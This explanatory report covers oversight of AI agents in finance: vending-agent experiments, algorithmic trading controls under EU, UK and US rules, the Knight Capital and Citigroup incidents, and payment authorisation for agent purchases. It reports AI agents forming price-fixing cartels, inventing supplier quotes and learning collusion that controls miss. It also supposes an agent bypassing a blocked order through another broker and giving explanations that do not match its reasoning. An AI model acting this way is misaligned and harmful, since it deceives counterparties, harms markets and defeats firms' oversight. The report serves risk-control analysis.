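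The next version, Claude Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it still invented price quotes to get discounts from suppliers. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also deceived suppliers, but Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra in a lie. Newer models do not reliably behave better. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal simulations. A firm that upgrades its agent's model should probably retest the agent as if it were new.

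Those cartels left messages that an investigator could read, but trading programs can reach a similar result without any. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, describes the Wharton simulation mentioned earlier. Nobody instructs the programs in it to cooperate. Each one learns by trial and error, placing orders of different sizes and, over many rounds, coming to favour the sizes that earned the most.

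A simplified example shows how this can happen. Two funds' programs detect that a share trading at £10 is really worth £10.50. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by half a penny, and both pay the final price. Each can buy either 25,000 or 35,000 shares, and the table gives the first program's profit.

| | Rival buys 25,000 | Rival buys 35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Program buys 25,000 | £6,250 | £5,000 |
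| Program buys 35,000 | £7,000 | £5,250 |

1. In a single round, the larger order pays better whatever the rival does. Two competing programs would both buy 35,000 shares and push the price to £10.35.
2. The situation repeats, and each program can react to the last price. If one places the larger order, the price rises further than usual, and the other responds with larger orders of its own.
3. The first program earns £7,000 once and then £5,250 for some rounds afterwards. It gradually learns that the larger order does not pay.
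4. Both settle on 25,000 shares and earn £6,250 a round. The price stops at £10.25, so whoever sells to them gets 10p a share less than they would if the programs competed.

A pre-trade control would not flag the collusive order, because it checks an order's size, price and value, and the collusive order is smaller than the competitive one. A cap of 30,000 shares would block the competitive order but allow the collusive one. A person approving each order would also see a modest, profitable purchase.

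Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a second way for trading programs to earn more than they would under competition, and it doesn't require retaliation. When other people's trades move the price a lot, a program may lose money on a large order through bad luck and stop trying large orders. If all the programs learn the same excessive caution, they all earn more.

The experiment shows that trading programs could harm a market even if no single firm's log contained evidence of wrongdoing. An exchange or regulator that can compare several firms' orders is more likely to spot this than any one firm. The experiment does not show that funds' programs are colluding now, because the simulated market is much simpler than a real one and gives its programs a very large number of rounds in which to learn. Real traders face changing conditions and new competitors, either of which could disrupt collusion.

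### How many mistakes do checkers catch?

Project Vend tested an AI checker, with poor results. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper agent an AI "CEO" whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO tripled the number of refunds and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

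People have a different weakness, automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output too readily. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen studied a similar problem in lending by asking people recruited online to predict, with an algorithm's help, whether borrowers would repay their loans. The participants could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and they did not adjust their reliance on the algorithm to match its performance. They were members of the public, though, and trained credit officers might do better.

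Training helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but perhaps not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

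An approver can often check an invoice against a purchase order, which gives a clearer answer than a shadow on a breast scan. But the radiologists were specialists doing the core of their job, and few people who approve invoices would describe that task as the core of theirs. People also ignore real warnings in finance, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 by dismissing a long series of them.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), however, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, in which participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. That is only mildly reassuring, because people may defer too much to both. If so, reminding approvers that the recommendation came from a machine will not solve the problem. A firm would do better to have them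 form their own view before they see the recommendation.

### Every act, large acts or a check afterwards

None of these experiments compared requiring approval for every action with requiring it only above a threshold, so the evidence for either is indirect. The table gives a rough judgement of how each form of checking would have affected the failures.

| Failure | Approving every act | Approving above a value | Monitoring afterwards |
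|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate snowboard | Would catch it | Would probably miss it | Would catch it, perhaps in time to return it |
| Surplus gloves and napkins | Would catch them if the approver could see the stock | Would miss them unless the trigger counted total spending | Would catch them after the money had gone |
| Illegal onion contract | Would catch it if the approver knew the law | Would miss it at $260 | Might catch it before January |
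| Invoices to strangers | Would catch them | Would miss them if the trigger covered only outgoing payments | Would catch them after strangers had received them |
| Worse prices from a weaker agent | Would probably miss them | Would miss them | Would catch them only by comparing many deals |
| Collusion without messages | Would miss it | Would miss it | Might catch it with several firms' orders |

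In the table, having a person approve every act looks best for the first four failures, but that assumes the approver is alert. The radiologists who went along with wrong suggestions had only 50 scans to read. Someone approving 300 payments a day will probably miss more mistakes and could let the snowboard through too.

Requiring human approval above a set value does badly because most of these failures involved small sums. That is partly because the agents in the experiments had little money to lose. A value threshold protects against rare, very large mistakes, which no researcher has been willing to risk the money to test. This evidence doesn't justify dropping the threshold, but the triggers that apply whatever the amount should cover contracts and outgoing invoices as well as payments.

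Monitoring afterwards is the only one of the three that can reveal a pattern across many decisions. It suits purchases that a firm can return or cancel much better than payments to strangers. It also needs someone who reads the reports and has the power to act on them, and the agents in Vending-Bench never had such a person.

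## How do trading rules limit and stop automated orders?

Trading rules require firms to check every automated order before it reaches the market, to watch their algorithms as they trade and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. A person approves the algorithm before the firm starts using it. Automatic limits apply from then on, and nobody has to approve each order. These rules are binding, unlike most of what regulators have published on AI agents, and much older. The US adopted its rule in 2010 and the EU its detailed standards in 2016.

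### One order and its checks

Suppose a London trading firm's AI model reads a company's results at seven in the morning and decides to sell 40,000 shares when the market opens. The shares last traded at £10, and the model sets a minimum sale price of £9.80.

The firm has to follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which the UK kept when it left the EU. RTS 6 fills in the details of Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and securities markets. MiFID II requires firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems with enough capacity, appropriate thresholds and limits, and safeguards against incorrect orders, according to *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls* by the law firm A&O Shearman.

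Someone designated by senior management must authorise the model before it goes live. The firm must also limit the number of financial instruments the model trades, the number of venues it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it can build up.

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires checks on the orders themselves. The limits in the table are invented, because RTS 6 prescribes the types of check but lets the firm set most of the numbers.

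| Check | The firm's limit | The model's order | An order the check would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 5% of the last price | 2% below it | A sale at £1, after a decimal point slips |
| Maximum value | £1m | £392,000 | 3,000 shares at £400 each, worth £1.2m |
| Maximum volume | 100,000 shares | 40,000 shares | 2 million shares at 20p each, worth only £400,000 |
| Message limit | 100 messages a second | One message | An order that a faulty program amends 5,000 times a second |
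| Execution throttle | Ten runs of the strategy an hour | The first run | The eleventh run |
| Market and credit risk limits | A £2m position in any one share | Brings the position to £1.5m | The same sale if the position were already £1.7m |

The throttle works like an approval trigger. After the strategy has run a set number of times, the trading system switches off until a designated staff member turns it back on. A person therefore makes one decision about the whole series of orders rather than deciding on each order separately.

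Under RTS 6, a firm may send an order that a check has blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader can't override the block alone.

Once the model's order passes every check, it goes to the exchange. Article 16 requires real-time monitoring of the trading by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader.

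Suppose the model mistakes a profit for a loss and sells 15,000 shares before the trader notices. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires the firm to have "kill functionality", a way to cancel some or all of its outstanding orders immediately in an emergency. Using it would stop the sale of the other 25,000 shares but would not reverse the sale of the first 15,000.

Cancelling orders may not stop an algorithm, which could send new ones a moment later. Article 14 therefore separately requires arrangements for shutting the algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and for managing any remaining orders and positions. A firm that has sold one company's shares and is halfway through buying another's to offset the risk could be worse off if it cancels all its orders.

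The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it could not stop one faulty model without also stopping the others.

EU trading venues must also have a kill switch of their own. They must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for instance at the member's request, and suspend the member's access, according to the text of the EU rules on Better Regulation, a legal information service. This gives a firm a second way to stop trading if its own systems have frozen.

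In the FCA's Handbook, the UK articles on pre-trade controls, monitoring and kill functionality are still dated 1 January 2021. The only newer article in the same chapter, on annual self-assessment, is dated October 2025. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* reports that the FCA has proposed moving the venue rules into its own market conduct rules.

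### The broker's limits in the United States

The US puts the main duty on brokers. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule. The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

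*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires controls that reject an order if it would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that exceed set limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. For example, a broker might give a hedge fund a threshold of $20m. If the fund's AI agent has already used $18.5m and sends an order for another $2m, the broker's system rejects the order because the total would be $20.5m.

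The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over these limits. By written contract, it may delegate some regulatory checks, but not the financial ones, to a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer. This is a legal version of the hard limit, because the customer's agent can't raise a threshold that another company controls.

EU firms that give clients direct electronic access to a market have a similar duty. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) adds that the firm's controls must be separate from the client's and that only the firm may change them.

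| | US, Rule 15c3-5 | EU and UK, RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Brokers and dealers with market access | Investment firms that trade by algorithm or give clients direct access |
| Single orders | Limits on price and size; rejection of apparent duplicates | Price collars, maximum values and maximum volumes |
| Total exposure | Credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit risk limits |
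| Runaway programs | Price and size limits over a short period | Message limits and execution throttles |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades | The trader and an independent risk function watch in real time |
| Stopping | Automatic rejection of orders; the text names no kill switch | Immediate cancellation of any or all unexecuted orders |

US futures rules are looser. In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, proposed rules called Regulation AT. They would have required risk controls at trading firms, made some automated traders register and given the agency access to their source code. Firms objected strongly to the source code provision, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020. Its replacement, the Electronic Trading Risk Principles, binds exchanges but not the firms that run the algorithms. Exchanges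 must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruption from electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The SEC traced the cause in its proceeding *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

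1. Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. One of its functions, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
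3. On 1 August the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. With no working counter, the server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.
4. Staff searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg there too.

Knight ended up with about $3.5bn of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15bn of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460m, or about $10m a minute during the incident.

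Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but it had no adequate check on the orders leaving it, such as comparing them with the orders that had entered. That comparison would have made the problem obvious, because 212 orders went in and millions came out.

Knight also lacked an automatic capital threshold for the whole firm. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2m limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. At the morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2m in less than a second. Knight clearly knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they hit their profit and loss limits.

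Knight's senior staff saw the positions grow, but their monitoring system sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

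The market access rule had been in force for about a year. Knight agreed to pay $12m in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was a small fraction of the loss, which suggests that avoiding fines is not the main reason to have these controls.

### Citigroup, May 2022

Knight's software sent orders without anyone approving them, but a person approved the faulty trade at Citigroup's London trading business. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58m but typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444bn.

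The trader checked the size in a field that relied on a data feed that was down, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of minus one. It displayed -58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58m. Other fields on the screen had the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. One warning should have given the value of the whole basket, but market data was missing, so it showed only that the system could not find the value. The trader overrode every warning the system allowed them to. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196bn, and the trader clicked "OK".

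The automatic controls did better than the trader. Blocks that nobody could override had already stopped 58 orders worth $248bn. The execution system rejected another seven orders, worth $7bn, and later suspended 242 worth $163bn. It was also set to spread its sales over the day. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4bn of shares in about 14 minutes, and an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The mistake cost Citigroup $48m.

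Citigroup had no block in London on the total value of a basket of stocks. The blocks that traders couldn't override applied to each stock separately, at $2bn. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670m each, and all were below that limit. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked oversized baskets since 2013, and its limit was $4bn by the time of the incident. The FCA found that the same block in London would have prevented the incident.

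Another control, which suspended trading in a stock once its price moved by a set percentage, had become too weak. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it for more than two years.

The monitoring also failed. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had passed the job to a desk that mainly watched clients' trades. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's system filtered out all but eight of them, and it emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trade ended. The trader eventually noticed that the desk's risk figures looked wrong, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders.

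The FCA fined the firm £27.8m, partly for breaching a rule that requires trading systems to prevent erroneous orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33.9m (*Final Notice*, 2024). 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, described the PRA's case as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

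This case suggests that human approval is not enough to make an AI agent safe. A professional trader had three chances to stop the trade. The size check gave false reassurance, the warnings were practically unreadable, and the trader accepted the final confirmation even though it showed the correct number. A cap on the basket works without anyone having to notice the error.

Both firms also checked the parts and not the total. Knight's child orders and Citigroup's stock orders mostly looked acceptable one at a time.

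### Hard blocks and soft blocks

The Citigroup trade probably did more than any other event to shape the EU's current guidance. ESMA and national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls in 2024 because of what ESMA calls the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics, evidently the same fall in prices. They found that most firms had such controls, but ran them in different ways and not always robustly. ESMA's briefing, published in February 2026, is not binding, and firms do not have to explain departures from it, but national regulators may use it in inspections.

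ESMA divides the controls into hard blocks and soft blocks. A hard block stops an order, and neither the trader nor the trading desk can override it. Changing its limits requires a thorough review involving the risk and compliance functions. Traders must not bypass it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may then go ahead with the order. Firms must have hard blocks, while ESMA only strongly recommends soft ones.

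A hard block must be set high enough to allow legitimate trades, so it can miss large errors. The $4bn hard block that Citigroup added on London baskets after the incident would still let through a basket almost 70 times the size of the one the trader intended. A soft block can catch such errors, but only if people read the warning. ESMA therefore recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. Multiple soft blocks should also alert the staff who monitor trading.

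The briefing also covers the kind of fault that occurred in Knight's Power Peg code. ESMA expects firms to apply limits to both parent and child orders and to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, to avoid "possible loops of the executing algorithm".

Firms should count how often each control triggers and use those counts when they revise it. A block that never triggers may be set far too high, as Citigroup's was at 15%, and traders may start to ignore one that triggers 50 times a day.

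### AI under rules that do not mention it

MiFID II and RTS 6 cover AI systems used for algorithmic trading, although neither mentions AI. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm determines an order's parameters, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. This definition includes both algorithms that follow fixed rules and neural networks.

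ESMA reads the definition of algorithmic trading broadly. If an AI system chooses the quantity, the rules apply even if a trader approves the order. They don't apply if the system only suggests an opportunity and the trader decides all the details and executes the order without an algorithm. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's note on the briefing, warns that even basic automated order processing could fall under the rules.

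Some firms use a neural network or a generative model to produce a trading signal, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often with no human intervention. ESMA expects firms to take account of this when they set their limits, including whether the signal technology is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. It also suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain or modify a machine learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change.

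A firm that buys its AI from someone else remains fully responsible for it. ESMA wants contracts to give the firm an unconditional ability to monitor, suspend or terminate the trading without the provider's consent. A trading firm that uses a large AI company's model over the internet can easily suspend trading by cutting the connection between the model and its order system. Testing is harder, because if the AI company updates the model overnight, the firm may be trading with a system it has never tested. The firm would be wise to insist on a fixed version and notice of any change.

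Responsibility is less clear when one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it. ESMA considers the executing firm responsible for complying with RTS 6, or both firms if both trade by algorithm. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, finds it unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant only outsourced trading. The answer could matter a great deal to a broker whose customers start sending orders from their own AI agents.

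The EU's AI Act adds little to the trading rules for now because it does not class trading as a high-risk use of AI. The Act's strictest duties therefore don't apply, though transparency duties may if a system interacts directly with people. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. CMS thinks adding trading to it would hurt competitiveness and go against regulators' recent preference for fitting AI into existing rules.

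### What carries over to learning models and agents

The checks on orders apply to AI agents almost unchanged. A price collar compares two numbers, so it works equally well whether the order came from a formula, a neural network or a language model manipulated with a fake news story. Credit thresholds and message limits also work regardless of the order's source. An AI agent can be far harder to understand than a conventional algorithm, but this doesn't weaken any of these checks.

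The location of the check matters more when the trading agent is a language model. ESMA suggests that firms hard-code blocks within the algorithm where possible. This works for a conventional program, which will follow a line of code that caps an order at £1m. A cap can't be hard-coded in a language model this way, and one written in its instructions is not a hard limit, so the cap has to be in separate software between the agent and the market.

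Soft blocks don't work well for AI agents because they rely on a person stopping to think when a warning appears. An agent trying to complete a sale could confirm the warning at once, and could retype the details without effort. A soft block on an agent should therefore send the warning to a person, which makes it an approval trigger.

Testing is also less useful for language models. A conventional algorithm that handles a scenario correctly will do so again if it gets the same data, but a language model may not. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one decision out of 1,000, at random. A test of 1,000 decisions has about a 37% chance of finding no serious mistakes (0.999 to the power of 1,000). At 200 decisions a day, the model would make one about every five days. Testing is still worthwhile, but the firm has to rely more on limits designed for a model that will sometimes fail.

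The definition of a material change also becomes harder to apply. ESMA defines it as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour. For an agent, that could plausibly include a new sentence in its instructions or access to another source of news. A model that learns continuously from its own trades may change every day without anyone modifying it. A firm could freeze the model between scheduled tests, which would somewhat reduce its performance, or accept trading with a model it has only partly tested.

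RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. Firms that use large neural networks may find this the hardest of their existing duties to meet. A language model can produce a fluent explanation of any trade, but the explanation may not match what drove the decision.

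A conventional algorithm whose order is blocked will normally stop or try again, but an agent with several tools might try to reach the same goal another way, such as by sending the order through a second broker or buying an option that has nearly the same effect. Each broker would see only the activity that goes through it. The limits that RTS 6 requires on instruments and venues help here, but the firm has to enforce them by connecting the agent to only one order system.

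The kill switch still works on an AI agent's orders, since an exchange can cancel them as easily as any others. But RTS 6 was written for systems that cause harm mainly by sending orders. An agent may also have sent emails, moved cash or started other agents, and cancelling its orders would not undo those actions.

Real-time monitoring was already too slow for conventional algorithms. Knight took 45 minutes to stop its orders and Citigroup took 14, even though both had staff who were supposed to be watching. People have time to react to an agent that trades once a day, but when an agent trades every second, automatic limits have to hold the loss to an amount the firm can survive until someone understands what is happening.

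These checks were designed to prevent erroneous orders and disorderly markets, so they do little to stop unwise trades. An agent could put a retired customer's £20,000 savings into one speculative share, and the order would pass every check in the first table because it is small and normally priced. Orders from colluding programs can pass too. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA's main concern about personal AI agents includes investment decisions made at speed and scale. Price collars and kill switches can't protect the retired customer, so the firm also has to meet its ordinary duties to clients.

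## When may an AI agent pay on a consumer's behalf?

An AI agent may pay for something if the consumer consented to the payment and the bank accepts it. In the UK and the EU, the bank must usually also have the consumer confirm the amount and payee at the time of payment, which an agent working alone can't do. The agent can skip that step only under exceptions that lawmakers wrote for other purposes, such as subscriptions. US law doesn't require the confirmation, but a consumer whose agent overspends may have to bear the loss.

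### What counts as consent

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which implemented it, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must give this consent in a form agreed with the bank. If there was no consent, the bank must generally refund the payer by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the payer's card does not necessarily prove consent.

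A consumer can consent to a payment well before it is made, as with a standing order. With an AI agent, the difficulty is the form of that consent. A shopper who tells a chatbot to reorder printer ink whenever it runs low has clearly consented to some payments, but the bank never agreed to accept consent given in a chat and can't see what the shopper typed.

According to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), the FCA-commissioned study of AI in retail finance, the current rules are based on the assumption that the customer starts the payment and the firm checks the customer's identity before the payment goes through. Even open banking, which lets licensed firms access a customer's bank account, needs a person to click "approve". Payments by an agent do not follow this sequence because the customer may set the limits days or weeks before the agent pays.

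### One purchase, step by step

In another version of the ink example, the shopper gives the agent a looser mandate. On 1 October the shopper lets it use any UK shop and spend up to £40 a month until the end of the year. On 19 October the agent finds a cartridge for £23.99 at Inkwell, an unfamiliar shop, and pays with the shopper's debit card.

| Step | Who consents | To what amount and payee | Proof |
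|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October: the shopper gives the instruction | The shopper | Up to £40 a month, any UK shop | A chat log that the bank never sees |
| 1 October: the shopper gives the agent a card | The shopper | None | The bank's record, if it checked who added the card |
| 19 October: the agent picks the cartridge | Nobody | £23.99, Inkwell | The agent's log and the shop's offer |
| 19 October: the agent pays | The shopper, if the bank asks for confirmation; otherwise nobody new | £23.99, Inkwell | The bank's authentication record, or just the card details |

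The shopper instructed the agent before anyone knew the price or the shop, and took no part after the agent found both. If the shopper later disputes the payment, the bank has to decide whether the original instruction authorized it.

*What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, proposes asking first whether the user authorised the agent to act within certain limits, and then whether each payment stayed within them. The ink purchase passes both tests, but it would fail the second by £3.99 if the agent had already spent £20 in October.

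That is a sensible test, but the bank can't currently apply it. The bank knows the price and the payee but not the limit, which the agent's provider knows.

### Two factors, one amount and one payee

Strong customer authentication is the European and UK requirement that a payer prove identity with two independent factors. They must come from two of three categories: something the payer knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the bank must also tie the check to a specific amount and payee, which the industry calls dynamic linking. It works like this:

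1. The bank shows the shopper the amount, £23.99, and the payee, Inkwell.
2. The shopper approves the payment with a fingerprint on a registered phone.
3. The approval generates a code that works once, for that amount and that payee.
4. If either changes, the code stops working.

This prevents a criminal from getting the shopper to approve a payment to Inkwell and then diverting the money. It also limits what the agent can do alone. If Inkwell sells out and the agent finds the same cartridge elsewhere for £21.50, the shopper has to approve the new payment, even though the price is lower.

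An agent cannot pass a fingerprint check. It could hold the shopper's password and read one-time codes from their text messages, but entering a code would then prove only that the agent can read texts. Sharing this access would also put the shopper at risk, because UK customers must take reasonable steps to keep their security details safe and can lose their protection against unauthorised payments if they fail to do so through gross negligence. It is unclear whether giving a password to a reputable agent is grossly negligent.

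There is a decent argument for keeping the rule as it is, because the confirmation stops fraud and might also catch an agent that is about to buy the wrong cartridge. But it requires a person to approve every purchase, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons that a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic".

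### Exceptions an agent could use

Banks may skip strong customer authentication in some cases. The table shows the UK's figures. The EU's are similar. For example, its figure for a small payment is €30.

| Exception | Main conditions | Does it cover the £23.99 cartridge? |
|---|---|---|
| Small payments | Up to £25 each, until the total since the last full check passes £85 or the count passes five | Yes, for a while |
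| Trusted payees | The shopper has put the shop on a list held by the bank | Only if Inkwell is on the list |
| Recurring payments | The same amount to the same payee, after a full check of the first payment | No, because the price and shop vary |
| Low-risk payments | The payment provider has a low fraud rate and sees nothing unusual; up to £440 at most | Possibly |
| Payments the shop initiates | The shopper has already agreed that the shop may charge the card | No, because there is no agreement with Inkwell |

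The exception for small payments would let this agent work for some time before the bank asked for a full check. The agent would then have to wait until the shopper picked up their phone. The exception also wouldn't cover a single £38 order, which the shopper's mandate allows.

The exception for low-risk payments covers larger sums, but it is hard to predict when it will apply. The payment provider has to look for unusual spending, devices and locations. If an agent buys from an unfamiliar shop at three in the morning, through a computer in a data centre, the payment could look a lot like fraud.

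The exception for trusted payees is probably the best fit. A shopper who limits the agent to three named shops could put those shops on the bank's list, so the bank would hold part of the mandate. But the exception has no limit on the amount, so something else would still have to enforce the £40 cap.

These exceptions remove the identity check but still require consent. Banks don't have to use them. Under PSD2, a payer whose bank didn't require strong customer authentication bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer acted fraudulently. A bank that is unsure whether an agent had permission therefore has a good reason to ask the customer.

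An agent's provider could instead become the payee itself. The shopper would pay the provider, which would then pay Inkwell. That solves the problem of the changing payee but may make the provider a payment business that needs authorisation. PSD2 exempts some commercial agents that negotiate or conclude purchases for only the buyer or only the seller. Freshfields, a law firm, highlights this exemption as one of those that the EU's new rules clarify or narrow.

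Variable recurring payments may be the most promising model in the UK. The customer confirms a mandate with the bank once, and a licensed firm can then take payments of different sizes within the mandate's limits. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) proposes a new legal right that could oblige banks to let such firms set up a mandate for a series of payments. The bank could then enforce the £40 cap. However, these mandates generally name the payee in advance, so they are better suited to paying an energy bill than to buying ink from whichever seller is cheapest.

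### The EU's new payment rules

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a third directive and a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation. According to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026), the directive mainly covers the licensing and supervision of payment providers, while the regulation contains the rules on users' rights and strong authentication. The Commission proposed both in June 2023, before shopping agents were in common use. Mills's claim that the EU is addressing agents' authorisation through the AI Act and the new directive therefore seems overstated.

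The Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on PSD3 and the PSR in November 2025, and member states' ambassadors approved it on 22 April 2026. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* lists the formal steps that remained after negotiators settled the text, including votes in both institutions and publication in the Official Journal. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expected publication in the second half of 2026 and a compliance deadline in the first half of 2028. Until the new rules apply, an agent that pays from an EU account must work within PSD2 and its exceptions.

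### Regulation E and the agent that overspends

In the US, Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts, has no general equivalent of strong customer authentication, so an agent can often pay with just a card number. Consumers instead face difficulty when they try to get their money back.

Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave someone a card, code or other means of access to the account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this even to people who exceed their instructions, so a consumer who lends a card to a relative for groceries is fully liable if the relative buys a television.

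Suppose a consumer gives an agent a debit card and a limit of $40 a month, and the agent spends $400 on ink. The company that runs the agent seems to be in a similar position to the relative, because the consumer gave it access and did not tell the bank to stop accepting its payments. If the ink arrives, the bank can also say that the consumer benefited.

The consumer could argue that the exclusion covers only a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and that software is neither. This argument would probably fail, because if the agent is just a tool, then either the company or the consumer made the transfer, and it isn't clearly unauthorised in either case.

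Theft is easier to classify. If a criminal steals the card details from the agent's provider and uses them, the transfer is unauthorised, and the consumer loses at most $50 if they report a stolen card within two business days of learning about the theft. The classification is less clear when a fake product page tricks an agent into paying a criminal, because the criminal caused the payment but the agent the consumer empowered made it.

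Regulation E has special protections for payments that a consumer authorises in advance, including a right to stop them, but only if the payments recur at substantially regular intervals. These protections therefore cover payments for a gym membership, but not for ink that an agent buys whenever the printer runs low.

A separate rule, Regulation Z, covers credit cards. It treats a charge as unauthorized only if the person using the card lacked actual, implied or apparent authority. A consumer who gave the agent the card may struggle to show that here too, though credit cards come with stronger rights to dispute a bill.

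The UK rules have no direct equivalent of the exclusion for people the consumer gave access to. A UK shopper could argue that they consented to £40, not £400, and the bank might reply that the shopper had allowed the agent to use the card. In either country, a separate card that the issuer caps at 40 a month protects the shopper better than the legal argument does.

### How the payment industry records a mandate

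Card networks and technology companies have started to build ways to connect a shopper's instruction to the payment. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global card networks have launched frameworks for agents.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, is a good example because it deals directly with consent. If the shopper is present, they sign a "cart mandate" that lists the exact items, the price and the shop. That fits the European rules well, because there is a definite amount and payee to approve. If the shopper will be absent, they sign an "intent mandate" instead, which sets the conditions for a later purchase. The ink would go roughly like this:

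1. On 1 October the agent writes out what it understood: ink for one printer, up to £40 a month, until 31 December. The shopper signs this with a cryptographic key on their phone.
2. On 19 October Inkwell signs an offer to sell the cartridge for £23.99.
3. The agent checks the offer against the shopper's conditions and joins the two records.
4. The card network and the bank receive a "payment mandate", which tells them that an agent was involved and that the shopper was absent. The bank can accept the payment, refuse it or ask the shopper to confirm.

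These signatures show that someone with access to the shopper's key approved those words, that nobody has changed them since, and that Inkwell offered that price. A bank could check automatically that £23.99 is less than £40. In a dispute, the signatures are far better evidence than a chat log that the agent's provider could have edited.

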